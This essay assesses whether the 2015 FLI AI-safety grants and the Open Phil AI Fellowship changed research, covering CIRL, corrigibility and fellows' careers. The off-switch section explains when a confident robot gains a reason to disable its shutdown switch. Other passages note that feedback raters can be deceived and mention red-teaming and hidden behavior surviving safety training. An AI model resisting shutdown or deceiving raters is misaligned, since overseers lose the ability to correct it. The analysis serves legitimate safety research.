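Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence over NSF and DARPA calls for proposals than it had expected. It based this on weak evidence, one reported exchange with NSF and a guess about DARPA. If the conclusion is right, advising an agency could be a much cheaper way to change what academics study than running a competition, because agencies fund so much more research.

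### How far the review supports each view

Open Philanthropy was judging its own grant. Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before joining the funder, and FLI staff read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000 for FLI's general costs in 2016 and later another $100,000, mainly to help run a further call for technical research. The three-year projects were only half finished at the time of the review. The reviewers mostly avoided naming projects, to protect them from unfair damage, so outsiders can't check the verdicts against what the projects later produced.

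These are reasons to discount the favorable judgments more than the unfavorable ones. A funder gains little by reporting that two of eight projects disappointed, or that its money probably made only a small difference to the competition's wider effects. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the substantial time he had spent. The funder also had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports, so its impressions rest on more than the public record.

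The nine projects that probably needed the competition are the best support for the view that the grants started new research. Some of the four projects that seemed most useful for the field may have needed it. The view is consistent with only a minority of the round needing the competition, but in 2017 it was too early to tell which of the projects would succeed.

The review gives more support to the view that the money paid for existing work, though much of that work was already about AI risk and did not need relabelling. Katja Grace's AI Impacts project is an example. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $49,310 from FLI for another year of the project, which was already running. Together with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, this was enough for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Without the grant the project might have shrunk or stopped, but the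 money did not change its subject. It is unclear whether the grants changed what the professors studied, because the only evidence is the funder's general worry and the incentives in FLI's rules.

Open Philanthropy supported the view that the value lay in people and standing by citing the Future of Life Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. It also praised a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, another of its technical advisers, ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Attendance is a loose measure, since the institute's list of grantees' appearances includes two blockchain workshops, in Sydney and Hong Kong. The low budgets also count against the strongest form of this view. A grant that can't pay for one student is a weak way to train new researchers, though it could still make the subject more respectable, which costs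 less.

The evidence is mixed on whether donors steered attention toward one picture of the risk, as some critics think. FLI funded research on legal liability, jobs and autonomous weapons, none of which depends on a belief in superintelligent machines, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had not unduly favored either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. But more than a fifth of the awards went to people or organizations in the effective altruism community, and Open Philanthropy disclosed many personal ties to applicants. Five applicants had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the Open Philanthropy staff who took part in its decision was a research associate. Another applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

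## Which 2015 projects became established lines of research

The Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the first year and a half of the grants. Its *2016 Annual Report* lists 15 workshops and five courses that the grants funded.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a generous count of papers, which includes working papers, technical reports and preprints. One report dates from 2013, two years before the grants began. One of the five courses is an online textbook. FLI matches the papers to only 18 of the 37 grants, although some of the others funded conferences or teaching and would not be expected to produce papers.

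A funder's list also leaves out other funders. Researchers usually thank everyone who funded a paper, so the acknowledgments are a better check. The acknowledgments for the competition's best-known result list FLI as one of six sources of support. For most of the smaller projects, FLI's own statement is the only evidence connecting the grant to the paper.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

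The clearest success was Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley on value alignment, which means giving a machine goals that match those of the people it serves. In his abstract, Russell warned against inferring people's goals directly from their behavior. For example, a machine should not conclude that people don't care about curing cancer because they haven't yet done it. He promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning".

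In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the program learns by trial and error to score well. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behavior. Russell had published on this since 1998, so the grant extended his existing research.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using the inverse method to align a machine. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning and correctly infers a desire for coffee may end up wanting coffee for itself. The fix is to give the robot one permanent aim, which is to earn reward for the human. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person is doing the task as well as possible. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because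 a good teacher would stop to show where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

Their answer, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human, H, and a robot, R:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world, s, and a parameter θ that describes what H wants. Both players know how likely each possibility was, but only H sees θ.
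2. Both players look at the current state and choose actions, a_H and a_R. Each sees what the other did.
3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, though the robot can't observe it.
4. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), and the players choose again.

The full game is M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S is the set of states, A_H and A_R are the sets of actions, Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and P₀ is the probability distribution over starting conditions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) over all time steps t.

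Because the players share a reward, H gains by teaching and R gains by learning, though neither behavior is written into the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. To H, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. H goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. R then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that H slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expected her to act this way would interpret two staples as a real preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own move but gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same arithmetic, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert who ignored the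 robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

They also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. This reduces the game to a planning problem for a single decision maker who can't see the whole state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a large simplification, but POMDPs are still very hard to solve, which slowed work on the idea for years.

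The first experiments were modest simulations of navigation tasks, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions and programs playing both the human and the robot. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The reduction to a POMDP assumes that someone can program the human as well as the robot to follow an agreed plan, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality".

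The FLI grant probably helped Russell's group pursue an idea it already had, and may have sped up the work. The paper came out in June 2016, nine months after the grants began, and Russell had named its central idea when he applied. Alan Fern and three co-authors had published a related model in 2014, in which a digital assistant infers a user's hidden goal, though they treated the user as part of the environment, with no reason to teach the assistant. The paper's acknowledgments list FLI alongside a DARPA program, a contract with a US defense research office, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, Russell's new center at Berkeley, and NSF, which supported Hadfield-Menell through a graduate fellowship.

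FLI also credits the grant with a paper by Bai and Russell on helping a planning program look further ahead by grouping similar states together. That sounds like ordinary AI research, which FLI had said it would not fund. But Russell had proposed in his abstract to study how machines should trade off thinking against acting, so the paper may be a legitimate part of the project. Outsiders would find it hard to spot relabelling in cases like this.

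### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers then asked when a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to resist because it can't achieve the goal if it is off. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

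For example, an action could be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot doesn't.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Propose it and let the human decide | +10 | 0, because she switches the robot off | 6 |
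| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting. The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about her interests, which are all it is trying to serve, and not because it has a built-in tendency to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

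"Rational" means that she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong call with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. More generally, with stakes of plus or minus 10, a robot inclined to act should wait only if the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95% sure of itself should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely sure has a reason to disable the switch if she might ever err.

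A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But by the same logic, a robot that is confident and mistaken would also not let a person switch it off.

They also analyzed a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

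Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices reflect her interests. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

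A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is useless. In simulations, this loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn. If it could find out more by itself, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

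*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2025 paper on building agents that accept changes to their goals, raises the more basic objection that the result assumes an agent already trying to serve the human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. I think this is right, and it limits the theorem's usefulness as a safety measure. The theorem still explains why a machine should be unsure of its goals, which is useful to know when designing one.

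Other researchers have kept working on the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the robot's ignorance as a random draw by Nature, a standard device in game theory. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human send information about her preferences, which the robot uses to estimate what she wants. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, which is what many researchers now call CIRL.

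### The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the later work

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Russell to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, about 35 times the average grant for a research project in the 2015 round. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that the center would focus on value alignment, thus continuing the subject of the FLI grant. FLI also lists a Berkeley graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI", which Russell, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths taught in spring 2016.

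Support for CHAI continued after its first grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that works with the center, and another $1,126,160 for the nonprofit to give CHAI a computing cluster. The largest grant, in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), was $11,955,246 over five years. The five grants total about $19.5 million, three times what FLI spent on all 37 of its projects.

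The 2015 grant may have helped lead to the center, since Russell's proposal was among those Open Philanthropy had liked in the competition. But Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and had little need for FLI to introduce him to a donor. Open Philanthropy said it wanted an academic center to help establish the field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject.

Two early follow-ups looked at how people teach. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) brought in cognitive models of human behavior. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which people chose ingredients while a robot tried to infer the recipe. Participants did better with a CIRL robot than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and most preferred it, though many said they had behaved in much the same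 way with both. One participant described picking ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, a form of teaching that the theory predicts.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remained "a poorly studied method for training AI assistants" nearly a decade after the first paper on them. They thought this was because planning under uncertainty about goals looked intractable, and because the method needs an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a test in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan.

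A standard learning algorithm failed. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the goal and the human's next action, then plans with those predictions. With a simulated human, it built about 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. Real people rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player corrected one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often fixed the rest.

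In 2026 the work became more theoretical again. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who must learn to cooperate over many rounds. Over time, its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

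At Princeton, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. They show why this matters with a building task that has two possible shapes. Placing a block on the side is the only sensible move for the shape the human wants, but it is also one of two sensible moves for the other shape. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the right shape, a side block can raise that to at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.3, the probability reaches only 0.46, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the human does. A robot immediately infers the right shape if it assumes the human is choosing her moves to inform it.

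Research on CIRL clearly continued after its grant ended. There is good evidence that groups without philanthropic safety funding adopted it, but less than the number of papers suggests. Much of the later work comes from Berkeley, and both Laidlaw and colleagues and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy or its successor for supporting CHAI, alongside NSF. Fisac, the senior author at Princeton, also co-wrote a 2016 paper that FLI credits to Russell's grant. The off-switch papers from elsewhere are better evidence, as is *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), which cites CIRL as the formal definition of value alignment.

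The Minecraft test counts as a later benchmark, though it came from Russell's own group. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning records of AI behavior into shutdown tests, cites Russell's 2019 book and the 2017 analysis of the off-switch game. These citations are weaker evidence than research that builds on the ideas, but they show that people who test AI systems know this work.

I would count CIRL as an established line of research, mainly an academic one. AI companies mostly train their assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing this method with assistance games, which would let an assistant stay unsure of what a user wants and ask, but in 2025 this was still only a proposal.

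### Estimating errors in unfamiliar conditions

Percy Liang's project at Stanford aimed to build machine learning systems that would keep working when conditions differed from their training data, infer the reasons behind the right answers, and detect their own failures. Developers ordinarily train a system on one set of data and assume that conditions will be similar when people use it. A self-driving car built this way might do well in most conditions and then fail without warning in a natural disaster.

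FLI credits it with a 2016 paper by Jacob Steinhardt and Liang on estimating a model's error rate from data that nobody has labelled with correct answers. This sounds impossible, but a simple case shows the principle. Three programs each answer the same yes-or-no questions, and for any given right answer, their mistakes are independent. If two programs have error rates e₁ and e₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

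a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂,

which means that 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Three programs give three such equations with three unknown error rates. If every pair agrees 82% of the time and all three programs do better than chance, each must be wrong 10% of the time. Nobody had to check a single answer.

This method depends on the assumption that the programs' errors are independent. If all three programs learned from pictures taken in good weather, they may make the same mistakes in snow, agree with one another, and look far more accurate than they are. Steinhardt and Liang's more general version also relied on independence between different parts of the data. Another paper from Liang's grant took a more cautious approach, in which a system answers only when every model that fits its training data gives the same answer.

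Thomas Dietterich, at Oregon State, wanted AI to cope with "unknown unknowns", meaning things its designers had left out of the model. His system would put avoiding unsafe outcomes ahead of performing well, and it would ask people for help when something looked strange. The paper that FLI credits to his grant is about anomaly detection, or spotting examples unlike the rest. It analyzes how much data a program needs to tell rare patterns from ordinary ones, which also look rare when there are too few examples.

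Dietterich and six colleagues gave a keynote on anomaly detection in June 2016 that covered benchmarks, explanation and theory. That is a lot for a project less than a year old, so the grant probably added to work that was already under way. The grant may have changed how he presented the work. His presidential address to the main US association of AI researchers in February 2016 was called "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence", and he gave versions of it in Shenzhen and Nanjing that May. As the association's president, he was better placed than most grantees to make the subject respectable.

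Both groups helped run Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, the workshop that Open Philanthropy later praised, at the ICML conference on 23 June 2016. Steinhardt, Liang and Dietterich organized it with Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. The program covered deliberate attacks on AI systems, learning that accounts for risk, and "red teams" that try to break a system before someone else does. One organizer, who had an interest in saying so, reported that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions. The workshop did bring MIRI specialists together with mainstream computer scientists on problems that both considered real.

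Handling unfamiliar data is now clearly an established line of research in machine learning, with its own benchmarks. It is hard to credit any one grant for that. FLI itself funded at least two other projects on the problem, Brian Ziebart's on worst-case prediction and another on when to trust the output of a deep network, and anyone selling a product that relies on machine learning has a commercial reason to care about it. I am much less sure that the particular methods these grants paid for became established, and FLI's list of results ends too early to settle it.

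### Oversight, biased choices and surveys

Paul Christiano proposed a middle way between supervising an AI system's every decision and giving it a goal to pursue unsupervised. The system would do what its operator would have done if involved. However, the system may predict the operator's choices wrongly, and some tasks are too complex for the operator to judge without help.

The second of these is now a major topic in AI safety, called scalable oversight. AI companies have a direct interest in it because training by human feedback depends on people recognizing a good answer. Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters can be fooled, which gives a system an incentive to deceive them. They cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and others as a standard account of learning from human feedback, which shows that Christiano kept working on related problems after 2015.

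FLI's publications for 2016 include no paper from his grant. The judges deserve credit for backing the right person and the right question early, but that doesn't show that the money produced the later work. Once companies had assistants to train, someone would have had to work on the problem even without the grant.

Owain Evans worked on a gap in inverse reinforcement learning. The method usually assumes that people choose well. Someone who puts off writing a paper until the night before it is due may care a great deal about the result, but an algorithm that treats every choice as deliberate would infer indifference. With Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, Evans had the program estimate preferences and biases together. In outline, it computes

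P(preferences, biases | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences, biases) × P(preferences, biases).

For each combination of preferences and biases, the program calculates how likely that person would be to make the observed choices. It can then infer that the student cares but procrastinates. But several combinations may explain the same behavior equally well, in which case the answer depends on the program's initial assumptions. Evans's abstract left open whether such a method could ever learn all of a person's values.

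Later researchers still ran into Evans's problem, but they solved it, for their purposes, in another way. When Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of human builders in Minecraft, their two simulated humans that pursued the goal almost optimally had finished 96% and 97% of the house after five minutes, while real people had finished 42%. The model they chose reached 44%. It combined imitation of recorded play with planning and did not explicitly represent particular biases. FLI also lists Evans's online textbook, AgentModels.org, among the results, and teaching material may have had effects that a list of papers would miss.

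AI Impacts, a small project, had promised to compare the brain with supercomputers and collect cases of sudden technological progress. It received $49,310 from FLI before it ran the surveys that later made it better known, which asked AI researchers when they expected machines to match human abilities. The grant abstract does not mention surveys, though Grace said the project no longer urgently needed support. This was the smallest grant in the round that led to lasting work, if one credits it with the organization's survival and not with the idea.

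### Projects that stayed small or spread elsewhere

Bas Steunebrink's team at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, studied machines that improve themselves. To get around the Gödel problem, the team proposed "experience-based AI", a system that makes small, reversible changes, tests them against experience, and keeps the ones that work. In the abstract, the team predicted "high impact due to its practicality and tractability". FLI credits the project with three papers from 2016, all at the same conference on artificial general intelligence. FLI's list also includes a 2013 report on self-improvement with some of the same contributors, so the work began before the 2015 grant. The approach suited a special kind of system. Most of the field went on to train large neural networks by adjusting millions of numbers at once, which makes small separate changes hard to find, let alone reverse.

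The Stanford project with the $100,813 award planned to write machine-checked proofs that four inference algorithms follow the laws of probability. These algorithms update a program's probability estimates when new evidence comes in, and each needed a different area of mathematics. FLI lists no paper from the project by the end of 2016. Like any verification theorem, such a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about the world. The algorithms also belonged to a style of AI that neural networks soon overtook. Machine-checked proof has broader prospects than this project had, and mathematicians and software engineers had their own reasons to develop it.

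Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon programmed mobile robots to describe what they had done, which the group called verbalization. A visitor could ask a robot about its route and get a short or detailed account. This worked because the robot kept a readable log of its sensor data and decisions. A large neural network has no such log, so researchers who want to explain one have to work out what its internal numbers mean. Interest in explanation grew enormously, helped by a much larger DARPA program that started at about the same time. But the research mostly turned to neural networks, which Veloso's method was not designed to explain.

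Two teams tried to build ethics into machines. Vincent Conitzer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong at Duke combined game theory with machine learning from people's moral judgments, so that a system would consider promises, rights and family roles as well as consequences. Francesca Rossi worked on systems that combine several people's preferences within ethical limits. Conitzer's first paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and outlined a research program more than it reported results. A basic obstacle was the lack of agreed right answers to train on. Companies now use human feedback to try to make their assistants harmless as well as helpful. This avoids building a separate moral system, but companies still have to decide whose judgments to use.

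MIRI's grant for formal work had six papers, the most of any grant on FLI's list. The best known, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Another, by Jessica Taylor, proposes the "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of actions that a normal agent might take, rather than searching for the highest-scoring action, which may exploit a flaw in the scoring. Ramana Kumar received a related grant to program a toy version of an agent that reasons about changes to itself.

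MIRI published its most successful idea on shutdown before it received its FLI grant. *Corrigibility*, presented at a workshop in January 2015, discussed agents that accept correction from their programmers and showed how to make an agent indifferent to its off switch. The grant was to improve these models, so at most it helped an existing line of research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their own game as an alternative to MIRI's approach. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) still credits Soares and colleagues at MIRI with the original statement of the problem, and *ShutdownMod* also cites them. The grant to Nick Bostrom's center at Oxford supported a third approach, by Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau, who showed how some learning systems can ignore interruptions in their training. Three of the 37 grants thus supported the same small area of research, which has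 lasted better than almost anything else in the round.

The policy and legal projects don't fit this test well, because they might succeed by leading to a better law or a useful contact without producing a benchmark. Peter Asaro studied who is liable when an autonomous system does harm, Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, and Wendell Wallach brought scientists and lawyers together for a series of workshops. Michael Wellman's study of trading programs in financial markets falls between policy and computer science. He and Hadfield-Menell received further grants in 2022.

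| Project | Main result | Did it outlive the grant? | Did unpaid groups adopt it? | Is it in later benchmarks, calls or agendas? | Other plausible causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russell, value alignment | CIRL and the off-switch game | Yes, with new work in 2026 | Yes, though Berkeley still leads | Yes, in a Berkeley benchmark and in citations by a shutdown test | Russell's earlier work, DARPA and NSF support, about $19.5 million for CHAI and its partner |
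| Liang and Steinhardt, changed conditions | Error estimates without labels | The problem did, the method is uncertain | The problem yes, the method uncertain | The problem yes | Commercial demand, similar projects elsewhere |
| Dietterich, unknown unknowns | Theory of anomaly detection | The problem did | The problem yes, the method uncertain | The problem yes | An existing research program, commercial demand |
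| Christiano, oversight | A research question, with no paper on FLI's 2016 list | Yes | Yes | Yes, as scalable oversight | His own commitment, companies' need to train assistants |
| Evans, biased choices | Joint estimates of preferences and biases | The problem did | Others met the problem and used different methods | Partly, in work on models of human users | General interest in learning from people |
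| AI Impacts | Continued operation, later surveys | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Other donors, growing interest in forecasts |
| IDSIA, experience-based AI | Designs for gradual self-improvement | Uncertain | No clear sign | No clear sign | An existing program that the move to neural networks left behind |
| Stanford, certified inference | A plan for machine-checked algorithms | Uncertain | Machine-checked proof spread separately | Not in this form | Demand from mathematics and software |
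| Veloso, verbalization | Robots that describe their routes | Uncertain | Explanation spread by other methods | Explanation yes, this method uncertain | DARPA's program, the rise of neural networks |
| Conitzer and Rossi, moral decisions | Frameworks for ethical choice | Uncertain | Uncertain | Companies mostly took another route | Training by human feedback |
| MIRI, formal work | Logical induction, quantilizers | Corrigibility did, but it came before the grant | Yes for corrigibility, uncertain for the rest | Yes for corrigibility, in a citation by a shutdown test | MIRI's earlier work and other donors |

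## Did the PhD fellowships change what students studied?

Many of the 2015 grants were too small to pay for even one graduate student. The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which made its first awards in 2018, fully funded its students. GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a notice for graduate students at Rutgers University, lists the terms of the 2019 round: $40,000 a year for living expenses, $10,000 a year for research costs, and tuition and fees through the fifth year of the PhD. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, offered the same sums to members of a mailing list for women in machine learning, with possible renewal after five years. She also welcomed students who were drawn to the program's mission and community but already had funding, so the fellowship can't have been what made a PhD possible for them.

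The judges looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to one's research. The GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for students at UC Santa Barbara, describes the last criterion as an interest in making good outcomes from "transformative AI" more likely. Applicants needed to be interested in the question but didn't need to have a project on it. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to discuss their work and meet other researchers. If the program changed what any of the fellows studied, these meetings may have contributed as much as the funding.

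### Five classes and 41 fellows

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share selected | Amount | Average per fellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | Under 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | Under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | Under 2.7% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 chosen, 4 funded | 397 | 1.3% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
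| 2022 | 11 | Not published | Unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

One student most likely gave up a 2021 fellowship. Open Philanthropy (2021) was already announcing four fellows in its 15 July newsletter, and its total differs from Good Ventures' by $300,000, roughly the cost of one fellow.

The average awards were mostly lower than the advertised terms would suggest. Five years of stipend and research costs come to $250,000 before tuition, and only the 2019 class averaged more. One reason is that many winners were partway through their degrees. Adam Gleave, in the 2022 class, was in his fifth year. The 2022 average is also low because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows. If Open Philanthropy's figure of $1,840,000 excludes that half, it paid for the equivalent of eight and a half fellowships, at about $216,000 each. Fellowships awarded partway through a degree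 also had less room to change what students studied, because students have usually settled on a thesis topic by their third or fourth year.

Most of these students probably had plenty of offers. Twenty-three of the 41 were at Berkeley or Stanford. Chris Maddison, a 2018 fellow, was a founding member of the AlphaGo project and already worked at DeepMind. Lydia Liu, a 2019 fellow, held a Microsoft fellowship and had won a best paper award at a leading conference. For students like these, outside money mostly replaces a teaching job or a share of the adviser's grant. It can also give them some independence, since a student who costs the adviser nothing is freer to turn down the adviser's projects. But the student still needs the adviser's time, which is easier to get by working on something the adviser cares about.

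### What the fellows were studying when they won

Open Philanthropy published a short profile of each fellow when it made the award. The table sorts all 41 fellows by the research described in their profiles.

| Class | Alignment, human values or safety as a whole | Reliability, interpretability, fairness or social effects | Other machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
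| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 14 | 15 | 12 |

Some of the placings are debatable. Felix Berkenkamp, who wanted robots to learn without breaking safety limits, is in the middle column but could arguably go in the first. Ethan Perez is in the first column because he was looking for ways to train systems to answer questions that people can't, which is close to the oversight problem Paul Christiano took up in 2015. Moving two or three people would not hide the trend, from none of seven fellows in the first class to eight of eleven in the last.

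The first class of fellows studied varied topics, and the judges in 2018 were not selecting for an existing record in alignment. Open Philanthropy funded Noam Brown's work on poker, Jon Gauthier's models of how people acquire language, and Michael Janner's attempt to reproduce human problem-solving in machines. Ruth Fong, who received a separate grant in 2022, was studying how to explain what goes on inside a neural network. Only Berkenkamp's profile mentions safety as a research aim.

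By 2022, Open Philanthropy was describing most of its fellows in the terms AI safety researchers use. Lauro Langosco's main interest was "AI alignment", and Erik Jenner wanted methods that would still work on arbitrarily powerful systems. Part of this change came from the second funder, the Future of Life Institute, whose *Technical PhD Fellowships* are for students who plan to work on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. All five jointly funded fellows fall in the first column. Without them, the 2022 count is three of six, not far from two of five the year before.

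Open Philanthropy's earlier grants may also have led some of these students to alignment. At least four of the eight had links to CHAI, Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded. Langosco and Cynthia Chen had been interns there, Jenner had worked with the center on learning reward functions, and Russell was one of Cassidy Laidlaw's advisers. If an internship at CHAI drew a student to alignment, Open Philanthropy's money did influence what that student studied, but it did so before the fellowship.

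Another possible explanation is that students began describing similar work in different terms. Zhijing Jin's 2022 profile presents her work on making language models robust and explainable as part of "inner alignment", a term for whether a trained system has adopted the goal its designers trained it on. In 2018 Fong and Aditi Raghunathan were also working on explanation and robustness, without any such label. Jin may well have chosen her research with alignment in mind, and she was also trying to align models with human values directly. But a count of profiles can't show whether students changed topics or just used new words for the same ones.

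The fellows' profiles are relevant to the complaint that donors crowded out research on present harms. Five of the fellows described work on fairness or equity. Julius Adebayo studied bias and privacy, and Pratyusha Kalluri hoped that interpretability would help bring about "a more radical and equitable AI future". Open Philanthropy chose both in 2019, so it does not appear to have been enforcing a single view of the risk. None of the five was in the 2022 class, but that class had only eleven fellows, too few to show whether the funder had lost interest in such work or the applicants had changed.

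### Careers after the award

Laidlaw is the simplest case to trace. When he won the fellowship, he was working on uncertainty about rewards and on scaling up methods for people and AI systems to work together. He deferred the fellowship until 2023, which suggests that he had other funding for the year in between. In 2025 he led the AssistanceZero project in Minecraft, which was on the same subject as his 2022 profile and had the same advisers.

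**Dan Hendrycks** (2020 class) had also started early. In 2016, as an undergraduate, he and Kevin Gimpel published a simple way to spot unfamiliar inputs by treating a network's low confidence as a warning, since networks tend to be less confident about such inputs. In 2020, Open Philanthropy described his aim as working out the components of safe AI, including tests of whether a model's behavior fits human values. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, in 2022. In 2023 the center published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of several AI companies signed. The fellowship may have given him time to prepare for this work, but he was already interested in AI safety.

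**Perez** changed direction, but apparently before he won the fellowship. His early research was on systems that answer questions about pictures. By May 2020 he was asking how to go beyond what human supervisors can teach. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), he and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that provoked another into giving harmful answers, which finds failures faster than testing by hand. He then joined Anthropic, where he helped lead a 2024 study showing that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behavior from a model.

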